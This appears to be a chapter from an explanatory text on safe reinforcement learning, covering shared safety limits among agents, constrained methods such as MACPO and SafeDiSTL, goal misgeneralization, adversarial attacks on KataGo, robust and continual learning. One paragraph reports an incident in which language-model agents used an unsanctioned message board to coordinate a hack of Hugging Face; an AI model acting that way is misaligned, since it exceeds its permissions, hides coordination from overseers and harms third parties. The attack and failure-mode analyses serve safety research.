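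Engineers can prepare policies for lost messages by dropping some during training, but they can drop too many. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025), a 20% loss rate in training generally gave better results than higher rates, and an 80% rate sometimes made performance worse, perhaps because the agents had too little chance to learn to cooperate. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, Koirala and Campbell (2026) trained a policy to act both with and without messages, so a robot that loses contact can fall back on its own observations. Their robots learned from demonstrations rather than rewards, but the same fallback could be useful in reinforcement learning.

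Preparing for one problem may not help with another. Li and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments on 18 simulated tasks, including robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power grids. They trained teams of agents under normal conditions and then disturbed the observations, the actions or the environment. Under mild disturbances, the teams that cooperated best also tended to be the most robust, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. Robustness to faulty actions did not reliably predict robustness to faulty observations, and teams that coped with a small disturbance to every agent could still fail when a larger one affected a single agent. So a drone team that has passed a test with lost drones still needs separate tests for lost messages and for a single drone with a bad sensor.

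## How can agents with different objectives share a safety limit?

Agents in the same environment may belong to owners with different objectives. For example, two delivery companies might fly drones over the same town, one caring mostly about speed and the other about noise. The town may still set a single limit on the total risk from both fleets.

### Shared rewards and separate preferences

In a problem with several objectives and several agents, each agent receives a reward vector. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) classifies such problems by whether the agents share that vector and whether they share a utility function.

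Drones that belong to one company all contribute to the same totals for speed and quiet, and the company decides how to weigh the two. Methods for one agent with several objectives therefore still apply.

Agents can also share a reward but value it differently. Players on a quest in an online game may all receive the same experience, money and equipment, yet prefer different quests. They still agree on which results are Pareto-dominated, so they can rule those out and negotiate over the rest.

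Agents with separate rewards lack this common ground, because a joint policy can be the only Pareto-optimal one for one agent and dominated for another. Hayes and colleagues note that this is true even if the agents have the same utility function, since each applies it to different results.

Rădulescu and colleagues illustrate separate rewards with two commuters. A taxi has a time of 10 and a cost of 20, which falls to 10 each if they share it, while the train has a time of 30 and a cost of 5. Suppose each commuter wants the lowest total, but Ann adds time and cost equally while Ben counts cost three times. Ann takes a taxi whatever Ben does, and Ben shares it because his total is 40 by shared taxi and 45 by train. If Ann's budget shrinks and she also counts cost three times, a second stable outcome appears in which both take the train. Sharing a taxi would still be better for both, but whoever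 switched first would take a taxi alone, for a total of 70 instead of 45, so neither has a reason to do so.

*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar dependence between traffic signals at neighbouring junctions. One signal's plan affects whether the other can let more vehicles through without treating some queues less fairly. An agent's Pareto front can therefore move when another agent changes its policy.

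An authority could instead choose the outcome that scores best on a measure of social welfare, which might include pollution and fair waiting times. It would need a payment system that gives agents no reason to misstate their preferences. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that such systems typically require near-optimal policies and exact statements of preference. Deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee near-optimal policies, and many users cannot state their preferences exactly.

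### When no outcome is stable

A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy, as with the two conventions at the merge. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, if players may choose their actions at random. His proof covers games in which each player's payoff is a single number.

*A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample in which two players each choose left, middle or right, and both receive the same vector of two numbers.

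| | Player 2: left | Player 2: middle | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: left | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Player 1: middle | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Player 1: right | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

If the pair is (x, y), player 1's utility is x² + y² and player 2's is xy. Since the two numbers always add up to 4, player 1 wants them as unequal as possible and player 2 wants them equal.

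Suppose both players apply their utility functions to the average result. If player 1 always goes left, player 2 goes right, which gives (2, 2). Player 1 can then raise its utility from 8 to 16 by switching to right, which gives (0, 4). Player 2 responds by switching to left, and the cycle of switching starts again.

In an ordinary game, random choice can end such a cycle, because a player who finds two actions equally good loses nothing by mixing them. Here, mixing lowers player 1's utility. If player 2 chooses the middle, player 1 gets a utility of 10 from always going left or always going right, but flipping a coin between them gives average payoffs of (2, 2), for a utility of only 8. Player 1 therefore always prefers a fixed action, and player 2 can always counter it.

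If the players apply their utility to each run, they can calculate the utility of every cell in the table beforehand. This gives an ordinary game with one number per player in each cell, so an equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem. At equilibrium, player 2 chooses the middle and player 1 flips a coin between left and right. Every run ends in (3, 1) or (1, 3), which is worth 10 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

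*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) shows that a game with utility applied to averages is equivalent to a single-objective game with infinitely many actions. Nash's theorem for finite games therefore does not cover it. This problem arises only when the utility is non-linear. Lin and colleagues prove that with weighted sums, an equilibrium exists even in Markov games with many steps. Weighted sums thus guarantee a stable outcome, but they can miss some compromises.

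A shared signal can restore stability in the counterexample if it tells player 2 to choose the middle and player 1 to go left with a probability of 75% and right otherwise. Rădulescu and colleagues show that neither player gains by disobeying if each judges the average result under the signal it has received. Judging results this way makes sense for a signal that stays the same for a long time, such as an hourly electricity price. If the players instead average over all possible signals, the instability returns.

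Without an equilibrium, agents that keep learning may never stop changing their policies, so a safety test this week may not predict next week's behaviour. Freezing both policies at any point stops the changes, but at least one owner will then have a reason to retrain.

### Two drones and one limit

Suppose two drones share an airspace and each can fly fast or slow. A fast drone makes 10 deliveries per flight with a risk of 2, and a slow one makes 6 with a risk of 1. Their total risk may not exceed 3.

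| Choices | Deliveries | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both fast | 20 | 4 |
| One fast, one slow | 16 | 3 |
| Both slow | 12 | 2 |

The best permitted result is 16 deliveries, with one drone fast and the other slow. It does not matter which drone is fast if one company owns both. But if the drones belong to different companies, each company wants the other's drone to be the slow one, and the safety limit does not specify which drone must be slow.

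If the drones split the limit equally, which seems fair, each may have a risk of 1.5. Both must then fly slowly, so they make 12 deliveries and leave a third of the permitted risk unused.

If the limit of 1.5 applies only on average, each drone can fly fast half the time. The average total risk is then exactly 3, and the average number of deliveries is 16, as good as the best permitted result. But if the drones choose independently, both fly fast in a quarter of flights, and the total risk on those flights is 4.

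They could avoid this by taking turns, with drone A fast on odd-numbered flights and drone B fast on even-numbered ones. Every flight then makes 16 deliveries with a risk of 3, and each company gets an equal share. The arrangement relies on the flight number as a shared signal. If B's count slips by one, both drones fly fast and break the limit on every second flight, twice as often as with random choice. The average risk is still 3, so a monitor that checks only averages would not detect the fault.

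### What the constrained multi-agent methods guarantee

In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) extend constrained policy optimisation to several agents. They note that agents can be safe individually and still cause a hazard together, as when two cars enter a junction unaware of each other. In their method, MACPO, all agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits.

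The agents update their policies one at a time, in random order. Each looks for a policy close to its current one that increases the team's return, given the updates already made in that round, and keeps its own predicted cost within its limit. Because the other agents' updates can also affect an agent's cost, Gu and colleagues leave a margin for them. They prove that

new cost ≤ old cost + L + ν( D₁ + … + D_N )

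where L is the predicted effect of the agent's own update, and Dₕ measures how far agent h's action probabilities have moved in the state where they moved most. If the right-hand side stays within the limit, so does the new cost. The safety factor ν is the largest cost advantage multiplied by 4γ / (1 − γ)², which is 39,600 for a discount factor of 0.99. The guarantee therefore permits only tiny steps.

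Under the resulting theorem, the team's expected return never falls from one training step to the next, and every agent's expected discounted cost stays within its limit. Strictly, this holds only if the initial policy already meets the limits.

Engineers could give each drone a limit of 1.5. Flying fast half the time meets both limits and allows the most deliveries within them, so MACPO could produce this policy. The guarantee would hold even though the total risk exceeded 3 in a quarter of flights. In this formulation, an agent's cost depends on the state and its own action, so it does not directly reflect whether the other drone is flying fast at the same time. Engineers could record the total risk in the next state and assign both drones a cost for any excess over 3. Limiting the average of that cost to zero would rule out even occasional breaches, because no flight could offset an excess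 on another.

The neural-network version has a weaker guarantee than the theorem. It replaces the largest movement in any state with an average over sampled states and approximates the costs. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) points out that practical updates therefore do not guarantee that every run meets the limit. The theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same. If wind doubled the risk at both speeds, even two slow drones would have a total risk of 4.

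Gu and colleagues tested MACPO on simulated robots in which separate agents controlled different body parts and had to avoid unsafe areas. Safety costs quickly fell to almost zero, even when training began with unsafe policies. They also introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian, which gives each agent a learned penalty for its costs. It needs less computation than MACPO, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it does not guarantee hard safety constraints.

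### Which agent should pay for a violation?

A single cost for the whole team creates a credit assignment problem similar to the one a shared reward creates. Zheng and colleagues describe three robots pushing a load that is about to hit an obstacle. One robot should push the load sideways while the other two keep it moving forwards. If all three receive the same penalty for a collision, they may learn conflicting corrections and get stuck.

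The method gives the team a cost only when a violation becomes worse than any earlier one in the run. If the load overlaps the obstacle by 4 centimetres, then 10, then 6, the costs are 4, 6 and 0, which add up to the worst overlap. The method then uses the simulator's equations of motion to calculate how strongly each robot's action influenced the violation. Suppose the influences at the second step are 50%, 25% and 25%. The robots' individual costs are then 9, 4.5 and 4.5, which still average 6. The penalty multiplier depends on the original team cost, which this division does not change.

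The table gives the results with one obstacle, averaged over six training runs. A run counts as a safe success if the load reaches its goal without touching the obstacle.

| Method | Reached the goal | Avoided the obstacle | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent PPO without a limit | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

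MACPO avoided the obstacle no more often than the method without a limit, despite its theoretical guarantee. This result shows how little the theorem guarantees about a new task, although Zheng and colleagues were testing their own method against rivals, and different settings might have helped MACPO. SafeDiSTL has a large advantage with one obstacle but almost none with three, where its safe success rate was 3.5%, compared with 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. The other methods also used a different form of the cost, so these figures do not isolate the benefit of dividing the blame among agents.

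The method measures only the size of each robot's influence, not its direction. A robot that pushes the load away from the obstacle can therefore receive as much blame as one that pushes it closer. Zheng and colleagues mention this as a limitation, along with the lack of tests on physical robots.

### Several objectives, but no measure of safety

SafeDiSTL measures safety under a shared limit, but its agents have only one task reward. Recent experiments with reward vectors tend not to measure safety under such a limit. In *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems*, Santos, Aydeniz and colleagues (2026) trained teams of simulated rovers to visit points of interest. In one task, two kinds of site counted as separate objectives, and more valuable sites were behind a wall. In another, the objectives were the rewards from the first half of the run and from the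 whole run.

Santos and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best of many policies and varies them at random, and gave a bonus to teams that moved around more widely. They measured *hypervolume*, the size of the region of results that the discovered policies match or dominate. It rose by an average of 18% in the first task and 48% in the second, which they call preliminary evidence. Neither task included a safety objective. Even if one had, hypervolume could have risen because the algorithm found faster policies at the dangerous end of the front.

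In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) let each agent learn its own preference weights while the team's weights stay fixed. One drone could then prioritize speed and another quietness if that served the team's overall preference. Their main result is a better Pareto front rather than a lower accident rate.

### Harms that come from the group

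Some harms appear only when many agents act at once. One car entering a city centre does little damage, but thousands can bring traffic to a standstill. Zheng and colleagues simulated six districts that send traffic through a shared centre. Traffic flow through the centre rises with the number of vehicles up to a peak and then collapses, so they set a limit of about 8,786 vehicles.

Agents trained only to maximise completed trips overloaded the centre, even though they all shared the same reward. SafeDiSTL reduced the time above the limit to 0.3% of what it was with these agents, while completing 71.4% as many trips. The other two constrained methods reduced overloading by about as much but completed less than half as many trips as the unconstrained agents. Agents can therefore cause congestion without being selfish if their shared reward leaves out the harm.

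Agents can also free-ride on the caution of others. Xia and Herrmann describe the related *lazy agent* problem, in which an agent contributes little but still receives a high reward because its teammates do well. Under a shared safety limit, the free-rider takes risks and leaves its partner to compensate by being more cautious.

Suppose each drone maximises its own deliveries and is penalised 5 deliveries whenever the total risk exceeds 3. If drone B always flies slow, drone A can always fly fast without being penalised. A's record then looks perfect, but only because B flies slow. If the operator replaces B with a copy of A and both policies are frozen, both drones fly fast and every flight breaks the limit.

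Further training does not necessarily solve this. If the two drones have identical policies and cannot tell themselves apart, their stable behaviour is to fly fast 80% of the time. Flying fast then earns 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 6, the same as flying slow, and both drones fly fast on 64% of flights. The penalty would have to be 40 deliveries to reduce that to 1%, because each drone gains 4 deliveries by flying fast and incurs the penalty only if its partner is also flying fast, which would then be rare.

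Agents that run the same policy can also fail together. Suppose ten drones fly together, and each fails on 1% of flights. If their failures are independent, all ten fail at once with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If they run the same policy and it handles unusual weather badly, all ten may fail together on 1% of flights. The average is 0.1 failures per flight in both cases, so a limit on the expected number of failures doesn't distinguish them, although an emergency service can cope with one fallen drone far more easily than ten.

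A response that is safe for one vehicle may be harmful when a whole fleet chooses it, as when robotaxis stop in the road and block an ambulance. Engineers could train a separate policy for each vehicle to make it less likely that they all fail in the same way, but the policies might then learn incompatible conventions.

Groups of agents can also cause harm by cooperating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's language-model agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is evidence that agents can coordinate without permission. METR's description does not link this behaviour to multi-agent training, so the incident is not evidence that the training methods described here cause it.

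## Why does a trained policy fail in conditions it has not met?

The delivery robot's dry-weather policy failed on the wet ramp because its inputs did not show the change. A frozen policy can also fail when its inputs do show the change, because it did not learn a suitable response during training.

### Small errors that grow

Suppose the delivery robot follows the centre of a path that extends 50 centimetres to each side. In training it never strayed more than 20 centimetres from the centre, and within that range it removes half of its offset at each step. A worn wheel then starts pushing it 4 centimetres to the left per step. The offset settles at 8 centimetres, where each correction cancels the next push, so nobody notices the fault.

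The wheel wears further and the push grows to 12 centimetres. The same corrections would hold the robot at 24 centimetres, but it has no experience beyond 20. If its corrections there remove only a tenth of the offset, the offset goes 12, 18, 21, 31, 40, 48, 55, and the robot leaves the path on the seventh step. The first few errors were small, but they carried the robot to positions where its policy was worse.

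Errors do the most damage in long tasks. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance at each step of making an error that ruins the step. If it recovers at once, it loses an average of 0.1 steps in a 100-step task and 0.2 in a 200-step task. If it never recovers, the error also ruins every later step, and the average loss rises to about 5 steps in the shorter task and 19 in the longer one.

Reinforcement learning offers some protection because it trains the policy in the states that the policy's own errors lead to. A policy that only copies human demonstrations lacks this training unless the human also showed how to recover from such errors. Even with reinforcement learning, a change in conditions can push the robot into states that it never reached in training.

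### Errors in the simulator

Training tends to widen the gap between simulator and reality that Kumar and colleagues described. The algorithm keeps whatever scores best in the simulator, and a policy can score well by relying on an error in the simulator's physics.

Suppose the robot has ten ways of driving down the ramp. Each returns 5 on the campus, but the simulator's estimate of each return has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the one with the highest estimate scores about 6.5 in the simulator and still returns 5 on the campus. With a hundred ways to choose from, the highest estimate rises to about 7.5 on average, while the real return stays at 5.

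More accurate physics would help, but it takes more computation. Szőke (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, used a simple "bicycle" model of a car because a precise one would slow the experiments and add little to a study of driving decisions. He expects his methods to carry over to more complex dynamics after some fine-tuning. That seems plausible for choosing a lane, but less so for braking at the limit of the tyres' grip. Tang and colleagues used an accurate warehouse simulator, but their policy only chose destinations.

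### Sensors that drift

Suppose the robot stops when its distance sensor reads 50 centimetres, and the sensor overstates distances by 2 centimetres more each month. After a year the robot stops 26 centimetres from an obstacle, and after 25 months it touches the obstacle. Every sensor reading is a value that also occurred in training, so a test for unfamiliar inputs could miss the fault.

With a second distance sensor, engineers could notice when the two readings disagree. But just giving both readings to the policy might not help, because if the sensors always agreed in simulation, the policy never learned what to do when they differ.

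### Confident estimates outside the training data

A neural network produces an output for any input, but training corrects those outputs only near the data. Suppose the robot trained at speeds up to 2 metres per second, where the return was three times the speed. A network that continues this line predicts a return of 15 at 5 metres per second, where the robot would topple at the first bend. The outputs of many common networks do follow straight lines far from the training data, although the slope may be wrong.

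A controller that picks the action with the highest estimated return is especially vulnerable to estimation errors, because it tends to pick actions whose returns are overestimated. A policy trained with PPO does not use its return estimate once deployed, but its action probabilities extrapolate in the same way, so it can become more decisive in conditions where it has no experience. Suppose the network computes a score d in favour of going rather than braking, and the probability of going is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). If d is 2 at the edge of the training data, the probability is 88%. Five times as far out, linear extrapolation gives a score of 10 and a probability of 99.995%.

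### The wrong goal

A policy can also fail while keeping its skills, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

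*Goal misgeneralisation* means that a policy stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct, but in the training levels an agent could earn it by pursuing either "reach the coin" or "go right". Langosco and colleagues argue that this may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

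It is also hard to predict which goal a policy will learn. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although the training reward fitted either choice equally well.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Training in mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within one corner region, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

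Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few exceptions in training may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000, and finding it earns a reward of 1. A policy that always goes to the corner earns 0.999 on average. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it may well stop at this policy.

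Their remedy uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the policy's own:

regret(π, level) = max V(π′, level) − V(π, level)

where V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. A second program searches for levels where the regret is high and adds them to the training. The corner-seeking policy has a regret of 1 in the exceptional maze, so the search keeps producing such mazes until the policy learns to follow the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the worst-case regret within ε of its minimum, the policy's return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels. This assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in.

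In the maze experiments, policies trained with ordinary randomisation learned the wrong goal. The regret-based methods were more robust but still failed sometimes. The proof also covers only levels that the search can construct, and it holds only if the reward is correct on the unusual ones. If every customer in the delivery robot's simulator waits by a blue door, no search will reveal that the robot has learned to look for blue doors instead of customers.

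*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that did pursue the coin in the changed levels. But the agent kept learning there, without rewards, so the result does not apply to frozen policies.

### An opponent nobody trained against

Random changes rarely expose a policy's weakest point, but an opponent can search for it. The best-studied case is the board game Go, in which players try to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play and plays far better than humans. Before each move it explores possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

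*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until it is too late to prevent their capture. The attacker won 97% of games against a version of KataGo making 4,096 search visits per move, and could still win when KataGo made ten million. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

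KataGo's developer gives a likely cause in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Rules of thumb about which groups of stones survive usually work, but they fail when a group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in self-play, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and misjudges looped ones. This weakness hardly matters in normal games, but the attacker exploits it in nearly every game.

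Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added ring positions by hand to a small fraction of its training games. The researchers then trained an attacker and a defender against it, in turn, for nine rounds. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the board more directly. Finally, they trained new attackers against each finished program. The table gives some of the results.

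| Defence | Visits per move | Win rate of a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% attack exploited a previously unknown tendency to give away two stones, rather than using a ring, and training it took only 6% of the computation spent on KataGo. More search often helps the defender, but the 56% and 42% results show that even deep search was not a dependable defence. After the nine rounds, the attacker that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits won 90% when the program searched less. *Beyond the Board* reports that one ring attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

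Defending against a known attack is much easier. The version with hand-made positions never lost to the original attacker, but after Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to as high as 92%. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program robust, but finding those attacks is difficult. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

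The newest defence with published win rates has been tested only against an attack that was already known. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates transformer layers with the usual kind, which process the board locally. In 720 games that began with ring positions, the original attacker's success rate was 23.91%, compared with 70.44% against an ordinary network. The researchers did not train a new attacker against their network, and both networks had learned from human games rather than self-play. In the Go Magic interview, KataGo's developer, David Wu, calls the underlying problem "still unsolved".

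The weakness also appears outside Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used PPO to train attackers against frozen policies in another two-player setting. The attackers learned to beat every policy tested more than half the time, with success rates of up to 96%.

These attackers could practise as often as they liked against an exact copy of their opponent. Someone who only meets a delivery robot on the street would learn more slowly. But if a company sells thousands of robots with the same frozen policy, a person who obtains one can practise on it, and any weakness they find will affect the rest.

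### Preparing for the worst case

*Robust reinforcement learning* deals with uncertain dynamics by choosing the policy with the best worst case. If U is the set of transition probabilities that the designers consider possible, the problem is

max over π of min over P ∈ U of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π, P ]

For each policy, the inner minimum finds the dynamics in U that give the lowest expected return. The outer maximum picks the policy for which this lowest return is highest. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish this objective from a safety constraint, which sets an explicit limit on harm. A robust policy may still cause accidents if the rewards for speed outweigh the penalties for accidents.

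The delivery robot's choice depends on how much bad weather the designers include in U. Taking the ramp returns 10 − 30q, where q is the chance of tipping over. Taking the path returns 6.2, and staying in the depot returns 0.

| Conditions in the set | Ramp's worst return | Path's worst return | Choice | Return on a dry day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q up to 5% | 8.5 | 6.2 | Ramp | 9.4 |
| q up to 10% | 7.0 | 6.2 | Ramp | 9.4 |
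| q up to 20% | 4.0 | 6.2 | Path | 6.2 |
| q up to 50%, and ice that cuts the path's return to −3 | −5.0 | −3.0 | Depot | 0 |

Adding conditions to U can lower an action's worst return but never raise it. The returns of risky actions depend most on the conditions, so their worst returns usually fall furthest, and the choice shifts towards actions that work about equally well in all conditions. In the last row, the robot is completely safe but makes no deliveries, even when it is sunny.

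Minimizing regret leads to different choices than optimizing for the worst case. If the set includes a flood in which every route ends in disaster, the worst case is the same for all policies and gives no reason to prefer a good one. Regret in the flood is zero, because no policy could have done better, so training concentrates on conditions where the choice matters. But minimizing regret can also favor a risky policy. Suppose q ranges from 2% to 20% and the robot cannot detect the weather. Always taking the path has a regret of 3.2 on the driest days, while always taking the ramp has a regret of 2.2 on the wettest. The ramp policy therefore has the lower maximum regret, even though the robot tips over on a fifth of its runs on the wettest days.

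Outside U, the worst-case guarantee no longer applies. A robot designed for q up to 10% keeps taking the ramp when ice raises q to 50%, and its return falls to −5. A robot designed for q up to 20% already avoids ramps, so it happens to be safe from the ice. Caution can therefore help with unforeseen changes, but only if they affect actions the robot already avoids.

### Training in many simulated worlds

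In domain randomisation, the simulator draws its conditions at random from ranges that the engineers have set, and PPO maximises the average return over the draws without searching for the worst case. If q is equally likely to take any value from 2% to 20%, it averages 11% and the ramp returns 6.7 on average. The robot therefore takes the ramp in all weather, whereas the worst-case method would choose the path. Raising the top of the range to 30% lowers the ramp's average return to 5.2, and the robot switches to the path.

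Varying a quantity slightly during training can prepare an agent for much larger changes in it. In the CoinRun experiments, an agent trained with coins at different points in the last fifth of a level could handle coins anywhere in the level. But engineers have to identify the right quantity to vary. *CoinRun* trained its standard agent on 100,000 levels, and the agent still did not learn that the coin could move.

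Random variation during training is also a weak defence against a deliberate attack. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker learned which of an agent's actions to remove during a game. Without a defence, the agent's average result was −2.45. Removing actions at random during training improved this only to −1.82, and training with a collection of persistent random removals gave −2.64, which was no better than having no defence.

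### Inferring conditions from recent history

A frozen network with memory does not have to take the same route in all weather. In the earlier example of the slipping wheels, a robot that takes the path after a slip and the ramp otherwise gets an average return of 7.2, higher than if it always took the same route. A robot that could observe the weather directly would get 7.8.

Rapid Motor Adaptation used this principle on a physical robot in 2021, with a memory of half a second. In 2025, LocoFormer used a longer memory to score more than twice as high as an older memory network on unfamiliar simulated robots. LocoFormer could also cope with a locked knee, which it had never encountered in training, probably because it had learned to handle legs that move in unexpected ways by training on randomly generated bodies.

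Memory can help with a change that training did not cover if the change produces familiar symptoms. Suppose training covered only rain, and ice now makes the wheels slip in 95% of runs and raises the chance of tipping over on the ramp to 60%, while the path stays passable. The robot responds to the slips as if the ground were wet and takes the path, so its average return is still 5.5. Now suppose someone stacks heavy parcels on top of the robot on a dry day. The chance of tipping over on the ramp is again 60%, but the wheels slip in only 10% of runs, as on any dry day. The robot therefore takes the ramp nine times out of ten, and its average return is −6.6.

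A policy with a short memory can also fail to detect slow changes. A sensor that drifts over several months is wrong by almost the same amount throughout any half-second, so comparing its recent readings does not reveal the error. The network could learn to infer a constant error from disagreements between sensors, but only if the engineers had included such errors in the simulator.

The robot with the heavy parcels might remember its falls, but if it never needed to change route after a fall in training, with fixed weights it may not use that memory to choose a better route. Updating the weights in service could teach it to avoid the ramp, but only after enough falls for it to learn.

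## Is it safer for a system to keep learning in service?

The robot with the heavy parcels will keep tipping over as long as its weights stay fixed. Suppose it has no memory, takes the ramp on every run, and falls on 60% of them. Its estimate of the ramp's return starts at 9.4. If it learned in service, each run could move that estimate a hundredth of the way towards the return it received. After about 20 runs, 12 of them ending in a fall, the estimate would drop below the path's return of 6.2, and the robot would switch to the path and stop falling.

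How much continued learning helps depends on how long the change lasts. If the parcels stay for a thousand runs, the frozen robot falls about 600 times and the learning robot about 12 times. If they stay for ten runs, each falls about six times. If an operator stopped the robot after its second fall and had engineers retrain it, it would fall fewer times in both cases.

Coursey and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover. Engineers can only approximate Martian conditions in training, and the rover will later cross unfamiliar terrain with worn parts. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes changes that affect machines on Earth, including daily and seasonal shifts in temperature and light, and gradual wear. It also notes that training for a very wide range of conditions can produce an inefficient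 policy. Most deployed policies still stay fixed, partly for the same reasons that engineers train in simulators and partly because learning on a real machine can become unstable.

### Learning from real mistakes

Faster learning would reduce the number of falls. If each result moved the estimate a tenth of the way toward that result, the robot would stop using the ramp after its second fall. But two falls close together on an ordinary dry day would also make it abandon a good route.

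Like the merging car that stopped trying to go, it would discover this mistake only by exploring, which means sometimes taking an action that currently looks worse. If it tries the ramp on one run in 50 while still carrying the parcels, it falls on 1.2% of its runs, twelve times the operator's limit of 0.1%.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of humanoid robots that learn after deployment, ranks three ways of learning by physical risk. Learning directly on the robot is the riskiest, even if each update can change the policy only slightly. Learning on the robot inside a safety envelope is less risky, and learning in a simulation of the robot's current surroundings is the least risky. The safer options rely more on learned models, so they can fail if those models leave out the change. For example, a simulation built from camera images might show the ramp accurately but still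 use the robot's old weight.

A system that keeps learning can also recover too slowly to protect a physical machine. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), researchers halved the gear ratio of one joint in a simulated two-dimensional walker. The walker could no longer keep its balance, and its reward dropped at once. Most measures were approaching their earlier values within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, but two minutes of falling could destroy a real humanoid. The researchers also report validating their method on a physical robot.

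### How a network forgets

A network uses the same weights in all conditions, so learning about one condition can damage its behaviour in another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose one weight affects the delivery robot's steering, and its best value is 0 on dry ground and 1 on snow. If the robot updates its weights using only recent experience, the weight will be close to 1 after a few weeks of snow, and the robot will steer badly on the first dry day of spring.

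The simplest precaution is to learn slowly. To limit forgetting, *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* cuts the learning rate of the robot's dynamics model to a tenth of its earlier value once the robot is deployed. But slower learning also means that the robot behaves badly for longer after a change.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, slows down some weights more than others. After training on task A, the algorithm saves the weights θ\*. When it trains on task B, it minimises

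L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here L_B is the loss on the new task, and λ sets how much the old task counts (it has nothing to do with the penalty for cost). Fᵢ is the importance of weight i on the old task. To estimate it, the algorithm takes a sample of states and actions from task A and averages

( ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θᵢ )²

This number is large if a small change to the weight would greatly change the probabilities of the policy's actions.

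Suppose the loss on snow is ½(θ − 1)² for each of two weights, both saved at 0, and λ is 1. The total loss is lowest at θ = 1 / (1 + F), where F is the weight's importance. A weight with an importance of 9 moves only to 0.1, while one with an importance of 0.25 moves to 0.8. The penalty does not cap how far a weight can move. If the loss on snow were 81 times as steep, even the first weight would move to 0.9.

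Protecting old skills makes new ones harder to learn. The version of EWC that Coursey and colleagues used adds another penalty after every task. If every earlier task left a weight at 0 and gave it an importance of 1, the weight can move halfway to its best value for the next task after one earlier task, but only a tenth of the way after nine. Researchers have also found a decline in the ability to learn, called *loss of plasticity*, in networks that trained for a long time without EWC.

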